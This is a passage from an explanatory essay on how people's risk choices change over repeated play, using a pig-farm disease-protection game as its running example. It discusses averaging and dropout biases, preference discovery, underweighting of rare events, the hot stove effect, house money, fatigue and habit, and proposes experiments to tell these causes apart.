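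The method can exaggerate a jump, because the block just before a learner reaches the standard by definition falls short of it. Smith and Ell checked this by simulating 676 learners with different levels of ability before and after the transition. The exaggeration was negligible for a jump as large as the one they had observed.

This artificial jump would be large in the pig-farm game if a researcher aligned players at the start of their first run of four rounds with full protection. About two-thirds of players who toss a coin each round would have such a run somewhere in 32 rounds. They would score 1 in all four rounds of the run and 0 in the round just before it, unless the run began in round 1, so players whose tendencies never change would appear to switch completely. A researcher could compare rounds further from the switching point, such as the fifth to tenth rounds before and after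 it, and repeat the procedure on shuffled scores to see how large a jump chance produces.

But some individuals learn gradually. Justin Harris, at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to the response rates of individual rats that were learning to expect food. Many started responding late, but their response rates then rose fairly gradually. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found both gradual and sudden changes in people. They analysed 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. A series of smooth pieces fitted most people's progress better than one smooth curve, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Between pieces, performance typically dipped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, as might happen when someone tries a new strategy.

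An average curve can also be more complicated than the individual curves behind it. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, participants practised tying a surgical knot 69 times. Most individual curves fitted a model with a single phase of improvement, but the group averages fitted a model with a fast phase followed by a slow one. Averaging fast and slow learners together can produce two phases even when each person has only one.

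Averaging may also affect the results on decision times in the pig-farm game. Langle-Chimal and colleagues fitted a power law to each group's median time, and it is well known that averaging can produce power laws. According to the textbook chapter, Heathcote and colleagues examined people one at a time and found that an exponential curve described their practice better than the power law earlier researchers had drawn from averages. The exponents for the four groups may therefore describe no actual player, and they could differ partly because players varied more in some groups than in others.

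Replacing averages with individual curves has its own risks. Estes and Maddox (2005) compared the dangers of the two approaches in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*. Individual data are noisier, and each pig-farm player provides only 32 scores, compared with the 500 per curve that Donner and Hardy had. Researchers therefore need to examine all the individual curves together.

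### Players who leave

An average can also show a trend when no player has changed, if some players stop early. Suppose 50 players always protect and 50 never do. If 25 of those who never protect leave before the last round, the average protection rate rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

This kind of bias is likely wherever people are free to stop. *A joint analysis of dropout and learning functions in human decision-making* examined 10,874,547 games of a difficult variant of tic-tac-toe, played by 1,234,844 people. Players' performance was correlated with how many games they played in total. An average over fiftieth games would therefore cover a different mix of players from an average over first games.

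Leaving out everyone who stopped early keeps the same people in every round, but those people may not be typical. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how to check. Of the 113 people in a many-day experiment, 94 finished and 19 dropped out. Because everyone's behaviour changed over time, the researchers compared each dropout with the finishers over only the days the dropout had played. One of the 19 was in the most extreme 5% of the range, about as many as chance would produce.

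It is unclear whether dropout affected the pig-farm results. Langle-Chimal and colleagues refer to nearly 32,000 rounds, but 1,095 complete games would contain 35,040. The lower figure may be a mistake. If instead some players did not finish, their trajectories had missing scores, and how the researchers filled them in could have influenced the groups.

### What to report instead

Four other statistics would show changes that the average hides. Turnover is the number of people who moved in each direction, as in the table for the Bari students. The distribution of slopes shows how far they moved. The spread of scores in each round shows whether players are becoming more or less alike, and the correlation between early and late scores shows whether the same people remain the most cautious. The next table gives these statistics for four imaginary groups.

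| | Average, first and last round | Turnover, up and down | Change over the game | Standard deviation of scores in first, middle and last round | Early–late correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always score 0.1, half always 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0%, 0% | None | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 |
| Half rise from 0.1 to 0.9, half fall from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 50% | +0.8 or −0.8 | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | −1 |
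| Half rise from 0.1 to 0.3, half from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6 | 100%, 0% | +0.2 for everyone | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 |
| Everyone tosses a coin each round | 0.5, 0.5 | 25%, 25% | Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

In three of the four groups, the average is the same in the first and last rounds. The correlation alone cannot distinguish the first group from the third, because a change that everyone shares does not affect it. Turnover alone cannot distinguish the coin-tossers from people who have changed their minds.

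With caution scores, researchers need a rule for what counts as a move. They could compare a player's average in the first eight rounds with the average in the last eight, after removing the effect of contagion, and count differences of more than 0.25. About 11% of coin-tossers would pass this threshold in each direction, so researchers need to report the counts beside those from shuffled scores. The slopes need the same comparison, and a histogram is more useful than their average and standard deviation, which would not show whether a few players changed a lot or many changed a little.

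The spread of scores is easy to calculate and doesn't require deciding which players have changed. In the earlier illustration with 279 risers, 228 fallers and 588 stable players, the standard deviation would start at 0.45, shrink to 0.36 in the middle of the game as the risers and fallers crossed, and return to 0.46. But the spread would stay the same if equal numbers of players moved from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 in every round, so a constant spread is not evidence that players are stable.

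In the same illustration, players' averages in the first and second halves would have a correlation of 0.74, which could be mistaken for stability even though 46% of the players changed dramatically. To interpret this correlation, a researcher needs to know what it would have been if nobody had changed. One benchmark is the correlation between each player's average over the odd-numbered rounds and their average over the even-numbered ones. Both correlations compare two sets of 16 rounds and contain about the same amount of random error, but the odd and even rounds are spread evenly over the game. If the odd–even correlation is 0.95 and the early–late correlation is 0.74, players' positions relative to one another have shifted during the game. Habit can also create such a gap, so researchers should make the comparison with simulated habitual players here too.

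## Finding out why a player's choices changed

Two players may buy less protection as a game goes on, one because they have decided that infections are unlikely and the other because they are tired of the game. Their choices over time can look identical. To tell such causes apart, a researcher needs situations in which each cause would lead to a different choice.

### Understanding the task

Some players start without understanding the rules. In the pig-farm game, a player might not realise that full protection takes three turns to build, or that it disappears when the round ends. Players' choices change as they learn the rules, even if their taste for risk and their view of the danger stay the same.

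Changes that come from understanding the game better should appear early and mostly affect players who misunderstood something. A researcher can test for them by giving a randomly chosen half of the players thorough training and a quiz before round 1. If the trained players choose from the start the way the untrained players eventually do, and keep choosing that way, better understanding explains the change in the untrained players' choices.

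The Bari experiment offers only a hint of such an effect, in the link between practice mistakes and safer choices on the price lists.

### Discovering one's own tastes

A player can understand that an infection costs $25,000 and still not know how much losing the money will bother them. The economist Charles Plott suggested that people often have to find out what they like. He set out this idea, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Caferra and colleagues summarise it as a claim that choices in an unfamiliar task are short-sighted and unstable at first, and settle down with incentives and feedback. Under the hypothesis, the underlying tastes stay the same.

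If Plott's hypothesis is right, experiencing the outcomes should matter even to players who already know the odds. *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2006) compared people who could learn from both thought and experience with people who could learn from thought alone. The Allais paradox is a common pattern of choices between lotteries that expected utility cannot explain, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Choices moved towards expected utility when people had both, and less so with thought alone. This fits the hypothesis, although experience could also have helped people understand the task.

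To study how people discover their preferences, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, gave 646 online participants artificial tastes. Each participant could spend a small budget on ten imaginary fruits, each worth between 50 and 80 points to them, or on bread, which was always worth 65. They saw only a rough guess of each fruit's value until they bought that fruit. The guess could be wrong by up to 25 points for some participants and 49 for others.

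After 20 rounds, participants had tried about 87% of the fruits on average, and only half had tried them all. Three-quarters of all participants bought nothing new in the last five rounds. Participants' guesses for the fruits they had never tried were about 15 points too low on average. This happened because people bought the fruits that looked good, which corrected the guesses that were too high, but didn't buy the others, so guesses that were too low went uncorrected.

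Stable choices are therefore poor evidence that people know their own tastes. Someone who buys full protection in all 32 rounds of the pig-farm game never finds out how it feels to go without. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), by the same three economists, shows that choices eventually settle but may not match what people would like best, and that risk-averse people are less likely to discover what they like.

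The experiment also shows how to separate discovery from mistakes. Because the researchers had set the values, they could tell when someone who had tried two fruits bought the worse one. Participants did this in 21% of choices, though less often as the game went on, and not knowing their tastes cannot explain it. But since the tastes were assigned, the experiment shows only how discovery would work if people needed it, not that people are unsure of their real attitudes to risk.

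To test directly whether players' choices change because they are discovering their own tastes for risk, researchers could tell all players the odds, then have half of them experience both a good and a bad result for real money before the first round. If the explanation is right, that half's choices should stabilize sooner.

### Revised beliefs about the odds

Players who do not know the odds may choose differently because their estimates of the odds have changed. A player who has seen several farms escape infection may decide that infection is less likely than it first seemed. Changes of this kind should follow the results each player sees, and they should largely disappear if the researcher states the odds from the start. A researcher can also ask some players to estimate the chance of infection every few rounds, pay them for accuracy, and check whether their estimates and choices change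 together.

Even careful learners can misjudge odds they learn from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 50 students written descriptions of pairs of gambles. Another 50 saw only two unlabelled buttons. Each click on a button drew a free sample from one of the gambles, and students could sample as long as they liked before making one choice that counted. Each pair went to 25 students in each group.

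| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The top row resembles a decision about protection. Most students who had read the odds accepted a small certain loss to avoid a rare large one, while most of those who had sampled took the chance. In all four rows, students who learned by sampling chose as if the rare event were less likely than it was. Psychologists call this "underweighting", and they call choices based on sampling "decisions from experience".

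Small samples explain much of why the students underweighted rare outcomes. The students drew a median of 15 samples for each pair of gambles, about seven from each gamble. Of the 25 students offered a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw the prize while sampling. Even with larger samples, more people see a rare prize too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% prize, about 392 see the prize fewer than the expected two times and 323 see it more than twice. Hertwig and colleagues also examined whether people give too much weight to their latest draws.

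To remove sampling error, Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, required participants to draw every possible outcome without replacement, so the odds they experienced exactly matched the true ones. Any underweighting that remains must come from how people use what they saw.

In Clark and colleagues' simulations of the pig-farm game, an unprotected farm catches the disease in about 7% of low-contagion rounds. A player who goes without protection in eight such rounds has a 56% chance of seeing no infection. *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* describes people who make repeated decisions with feedback as behaving as if "it won't happen to me".

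Researchers could use the existing data to test whether players stop buying protection because they underweight rare events. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* describes underweighting as a consistent finding for events with less than a 20% chance. At high contagion, unprotected farms catch the disease about 42% of the time, so players should not underweight infection there. If underweighting explains the change, purchases should fall mainly in low-contagion rounds. Growing boredom or a new taste for risk would tend to lower purchases at both contagion levels.

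### The hot stove effect

People may also repeat choices that turned out well and drop those that turned out badly, without forming any view of the odds. Psychologists call this reinforcement, and it can make people look increasingly risk-averse, as Denrell and March (2001) pointed out in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They named this result the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells it, the cat sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a hot or cold one again.

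For example, a risky option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a safe option pays 0. The learner keeps an estimate of what the risky option is worth, starting at 0, and chooses that option as long as the estimate is not negative. After each risky choice, the estimate moves halfway to the payoff.

A win in the first round raises the estimate to 0.5, and a second win raises it to 0.75. A loss in the first round lowers it to −0.5, and the learner switches to the safe option. From then on the learner sees only zeros from the safe option, which carry no information about the risky one, so the estimate never recovers. A loss after one or more wins has the same effect, because the estimate is always below 1 and moving it halfway to −1 makes it negative.

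One loss therefore ends risk-taking for good, and only learners who have won every time keep taking the risk. The table compares them with learners who get full feedback, who see what the risky option would have paid even when they did not choose it.

| After round | Still willing to take the risk, own payoffs only | Average estimate | Willing to take the risk, full feedback | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
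| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | −0.13 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | −0.22 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 3% | −0.30 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −0.33 | 50% | 0 |

With full feedback, a learner whose estimate of the risky option has dropped to −0.5 raises it to 0.25 after seeing a win, and takes the risk again. After any round with full feedback, half the learners are willing to take the risk. Without full feedback, seven in eight learners have given up on the risky option after three rounds, although the two options are worth the same on average and nobody's preference has changed. A researcher who looked only at the choices would conclude that most of the group had become risk-averse.

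The learner in the example gives up quickly because it moves its estimate halfway toward each new payoff, the smallest step at which a single loss always ends risk-taking. Learners that instead average all their payoffs so far give up more slowly, but 62.5% of them have stopped taking risks after three rounds and 86% after 32.

People can come to underestimate a risky option without giving it up completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) considers learners who draw two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. They draw ten more if the first two average above zero, and only one more otherwise. A bad start therefore carries more weight in the final average, because fewer later payoffs dilute it. Across learners, the final average is too low by 0.14 standard deviations of the payoff, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. The bias is proportional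 to the spread of payoffs, so learners underestimate the riskiest options most.

Ideal reasoning does not fully remove the problem. Bayesian learners update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but Denrell proves that most of them end up too pessimistic if they sample more after a good start and both payoffs and prior beliefs are bell-shaped. Their beliefs are still right on average because a minority are too optimistic.

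Learning rules can produce choices that look like attitudes to risk. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, identify rules that use no beliefs about probabilities but lead in the long run to the choices of a risk-averse expected utility maximiser. Other rules lead to the choices of a risk-seeking maximiser. A value of r fitted to late choices may therefore reflect how a player learns rather than how much they dislike risk.

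### How strong the effect is in people

People try a risky option again after a loss far more often than these simple learners do. Yechiam and Ert (2010), in *Risk attitude in decision making*, had 50 people choose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 0, and the other won or lost 1,000 points with equal chance. Participants did not know the odds and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. The halfway learner would take the risk in about two rounds out of 100, and the averaging learner in about 15. The participants took it in 55% of rounds, so they must often have tried again after losses.

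The same people took the risk only 28% of the time when the experimenters added 1,000 to each payoff, so that the safe button paid 1,000 and the risky one paid 2,000 or nothing. A learner who judges the risky button by comparing it with the safe one would behave the same way in both cases, so the hot stove effect cannot explain the difference.

Full feedback gives a cleaner measure of how much the missing information matters. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, one option became better or worse during the task. People adapted more slowly when it improved, as the hot stove effect predicts, because someone avoiding an option cannot see it improve.

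| Feedback | Best choices after an option improved | Best choices after it worsened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen option only | 44% | 67% | 23 points |
| Both options | 52% | 64% | 12 points |

Full feedback cut the gap roughly in half, so missing information plausibly explains part of it. The remaining gap must have another cause.

In the pig-farm game, the effect could work in both directions. A player who skips protection and has an infected farm may start buying protection every time. That player would join the rising group and might never learn that most unprotected farms stay healthy when contagion is low. Another player may pay for full protection, have an infected farm anyway, and decide that protection is useless. That player would join the falling group and might never see how much protection helps.

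Researchers could test this by having the computer replay each round with the same random numbers but the opposite choice, then showing half the players what would have happened to their farm. If missing information causes the drift, these players should drift less than the others in both directions.

### A small win ten months earlier

Reinforcement may last much longer than a laboratory session. Angerer, Dutcher and colleagues (2021), in *The formation of risk preferences through small-scale events*, studied primary school children in Meran, Italy. The children first chose three times between two tokens for certain and a lottery with an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. The experimenters picked one of the three choices at random to count. The main analysis covers the 759 children who had chosen the lottery once or twice, because for them chance decided whether they played it.

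Ten months later, each child received five tokens and could bet any number of them on an even chance of doubling the bet or losing it. The bet neither gained nor lost anything on average.

| Result ten months earlier | Children | Average bet (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Won the lottery | 221 | 2.56 |
| Lost the lottery | 220 | 2.25 |
| Received the safe amount | 318 | 2.27 |

Winners bet about an eighth more than the other children. Losers bet about the same as children who had not played, so winning seems to have made children bolder, and there is no sign that losing made them more cautious. The hot stove effect depends on losses influencing later choices for longer than wins do. It can arise only when players can avoid an option and so stop learning about it, but here every child received the same simple offer with known odds.

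Remembering the win did not seem to matter. Only 44% of winners and 30% of losers recalled their result correctly, and what children remembered did not predict their bets once the researchers controlled for the actual result. The children therefore probably did not consciously calculate their bets from the earlier lottery.

Angerer and colleagues argue that the stated odds also rule out changed beliefs about the chance of winning. This is mostly convincing, but a child can accept that a coin is fair and still feel lucky, and the researchers did not ask the children how likely they thought they were to win.

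### Gains, losses and wealth

A player's total so far may matter as well as the latest result. In 1990, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described two such effects. After a gain, people may gamble more freely because they feel they are playing with the casino's money, or "house money". After a loss, they may be drawn to gambles that offer a chance to break even.

These effects should appear even when the money doesn't depend on the player's choices. To test for them, a researcher can give every player in one group an announced bonus halfway through the game. The bonus makes them richer without teaching them about infections or rewarding a particular choice. It also avoids suggesting that they are lucky, as a prize draw might.

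Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, tested whether people accept gambles with possible losses only because the experimenter's money would cover the losses. They recruited 72 students for two experiments at once, so that any losses would come out of pay for unrelated work. Of these students, 58% preferred to win or lose 20 shekels rather than win or lose 10. When the researchers added 20 shekels to every payoff, so that nobody could lose, only 31% chose the wider gamble. The results were similar to those of an earlier study in which a participation fee covered the losses. House money did not explain the willingness to risk losses, although a single gamble is weak evidence about the effect of earnings that build up over 32 rounds.

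In *On the change of risk aversion in wealth*, Huber, Jaspersen and colleagues (2022) followed people as their wealth changed. They built a free mobile game in which players defend a base and earn a currency that they can spend only inside the game. After each successful round, the player chose between a safe amount and an even chance of a high or low prize. The data cover 19,400 such choices by 2,216 players.

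The researchers randomly assigned players to one of two versions of the game. In one, the lottery always paid 150 or 10 units, and the safe amount varied between 60 and 90. In the other, the lottery paid 15% or 1% of the player's current wealth, and the safe amount varied between 6% and 9% of it. Richer players were less averse to risk in both versions. The result from the second version is further evidence against the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, under which choices stay the same when wealth and stakes grow in proportion.

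In the mobile game, players who bought something became poorer while their experience kept growing, which helped to separate the effect of wealth from that of experience. Pig-farm players cannot spend their earnings during the game, but wealth should have little effect on their choices, because attitude to risk barely affects the value of protection once they have built up some earnings.

The mobile-game players also tended to act as if a lucky streak would continue, a belief known as the hot hand fallacy. This can look like a house money effect, since both make people take more risks after a win. The announced bonus would distinguish the two, because it adds money without a winning streak.

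### Fatigue and habit

Huber and colleagues found that, in some of the decisions, players seemed to follow a rule of always taking the safe option. A player who follows this rule no longer has to compare the amounts. Players may choose the rule deliberately and then keep following it out of habit, or they may adopt it when tired to save effort.

Tired players should respond less to things that used to affect their choices, such as the contagion rate. Giving a randomly chosen half of the players a break, or raising the stakes late in the game, should restore the earlier responses. A habit may survive a break. To test for one, a researcher can require players to make the opposite choice for a few rounds and then let them choose freely again. Players should return to their original choice immediately if they really prefer it, but may not if it was only a habit.

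Caution can also grow when players see no results. In another of Ert and Erev's studies, people made 90 choices between gambles without learning any outcomes. They showed no particular dislike of losses in the early choices. They developed one later when the options were worth about the same on average, but not when some options were clearly better. Ert and Erev suggest that people increasingly use simple rules, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, when doing so barely lowers their average payoff.

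Choices in a comparison group that sees no results may also change over time. Researchers should subtract this change from the change in the main group instead of assuming it is zero.

### Changing attitudes in a livestock-disease model

Knowing why players change also matters for predicting real outbreaks. Bucini, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting livestock disease dynamics to human learning and biosecurity decisions*, used results from the pig-farm research to build a computer model of pig production in North Carolina. Each simulated producer is risk-averse, opportunist or risk-tolerant, and can switch types during the simulation.

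In the model, producers are more likely to invest in protection when a vet reports more infected farms nearby. Their compliance with hygiene rules declines slowly while their animals are healthy and returns to its maximum when symptoms appear. But changes of type do not depend on what happens to the producer. The researchers estimated from the game data how often people change and assigned each producer a rule at the start. They chose this approach because so many things might cause a change in attitude.

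In one experiment, the producers began as half opportunist and half risk-tolerant. When they could change type, they ended up 47% risk-averse, 30% opportunist and 23% risk-tolerant. Bucini and colleagues compared this with a version in which nobody changed type, running each 500 times in three scenarios. Investment in protection differed, but total infections did not differ significantly in any scenario. The disease had already spread by the time the producers became more cautious. The changes of type affected the trend only where producers waited longest before investing, keeping infections level when they would otherwise have risen.

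The result might be different if the model included what causes producers' choices to change. If infections make producers cautious, caution would spread fastest where the disease is worst, whereas if long healthy periods make them bold, protection would be weakest just before the next outbreak. These two causes could produce the same overall proportions of each type but very different epidemics.

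### Do tastes themselves change?

Most of the causes so far don't change a player's underlying taste for risk. In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should assume tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, income, knowledge or skill. On this view, someone who comes to enjoy music more has the same tastes as before but has become better at listening. A pig-farm player who starts buying protection has likewise learned something about infections, or become richer or poorer.

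The main argument for this view is that it pushes researchers towards claims that can turn out to be wrong, such as claims about beliefs or wealth, whereas a change in tastes can explain any behaviour after the fact. Researchers who look further can find explanations such as the hot stove effect, which accounts for growing caution without any change in taste. Plott's hypothesis that people discover tastes they already have is also on this side of the dispute.

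Other researchers think that experience forms preferences. Delaney and colleagues note that many psychological models contain no stable preferences for people to discover. Angerer and colleagues interpret the Meran results as preferences forming in childhood. Their case is fairly strong, because chance decided who won, the odds were known, the prizes were tiny and the effect lasted ten months.

Choices alone cannot show whether a player's preferences or beliefs changed. Researchers can always attribute a change in choices to a hidden belief, such as feeling lucky, or call whatever remains unexplained a change in preference. They therefore have to measure the hidden causes separately.

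One way is to repeat the Meran experiment but, before the second lottery, ask each child to predict how many of ten such bets they would win, with a reward for accuracy. If earlier winners make the same predictions as earlier losers but still bet more, feeling lucky is no longer a good explanation. If they predict more wins, the result supports Stigler and Becker.

Varying how many times people play a gamble could show whether they are forming a taste or discovering one they already had. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, point out that people need to try a new behaviour only once to discover an existing preference. With a gamble, they would need to experience each possible result at least once. A researcher could randomly assign people to play a gamble with known odds 2, 8 or 32 times, ensuring that everyone both wins and loses. A discovered taste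 should appear after the first few plays and then stay the same, whereas a taste created by experience could keep growing.

People's plans may also reveal whether they expect to learn about themselves. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) proves that a researcher can identify this kind of learning from choices between packages that combine something to try now with a menu to choose from later. Someone who is sure of their tastes and knows the odds gains nothing from a longer menu that adds only options they would not choose today, but someone who expects to discover their tastes may value the extra options.

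A simpler test in the pig-farm game would be to add a few rounds with stated infection odds before and after the main 32. If a player in the rising group makes the same choices in both sets, they probably bought more protection during the game because they had come to expect more infections. If they buy more protection in the second set than in the first, a changed belief about the odds doesn't explain the increase well. The researcher would then need the bonus, the break and the forced switch to distinguish a changed taste for risk from the effects of wealth, fatigue and habit.
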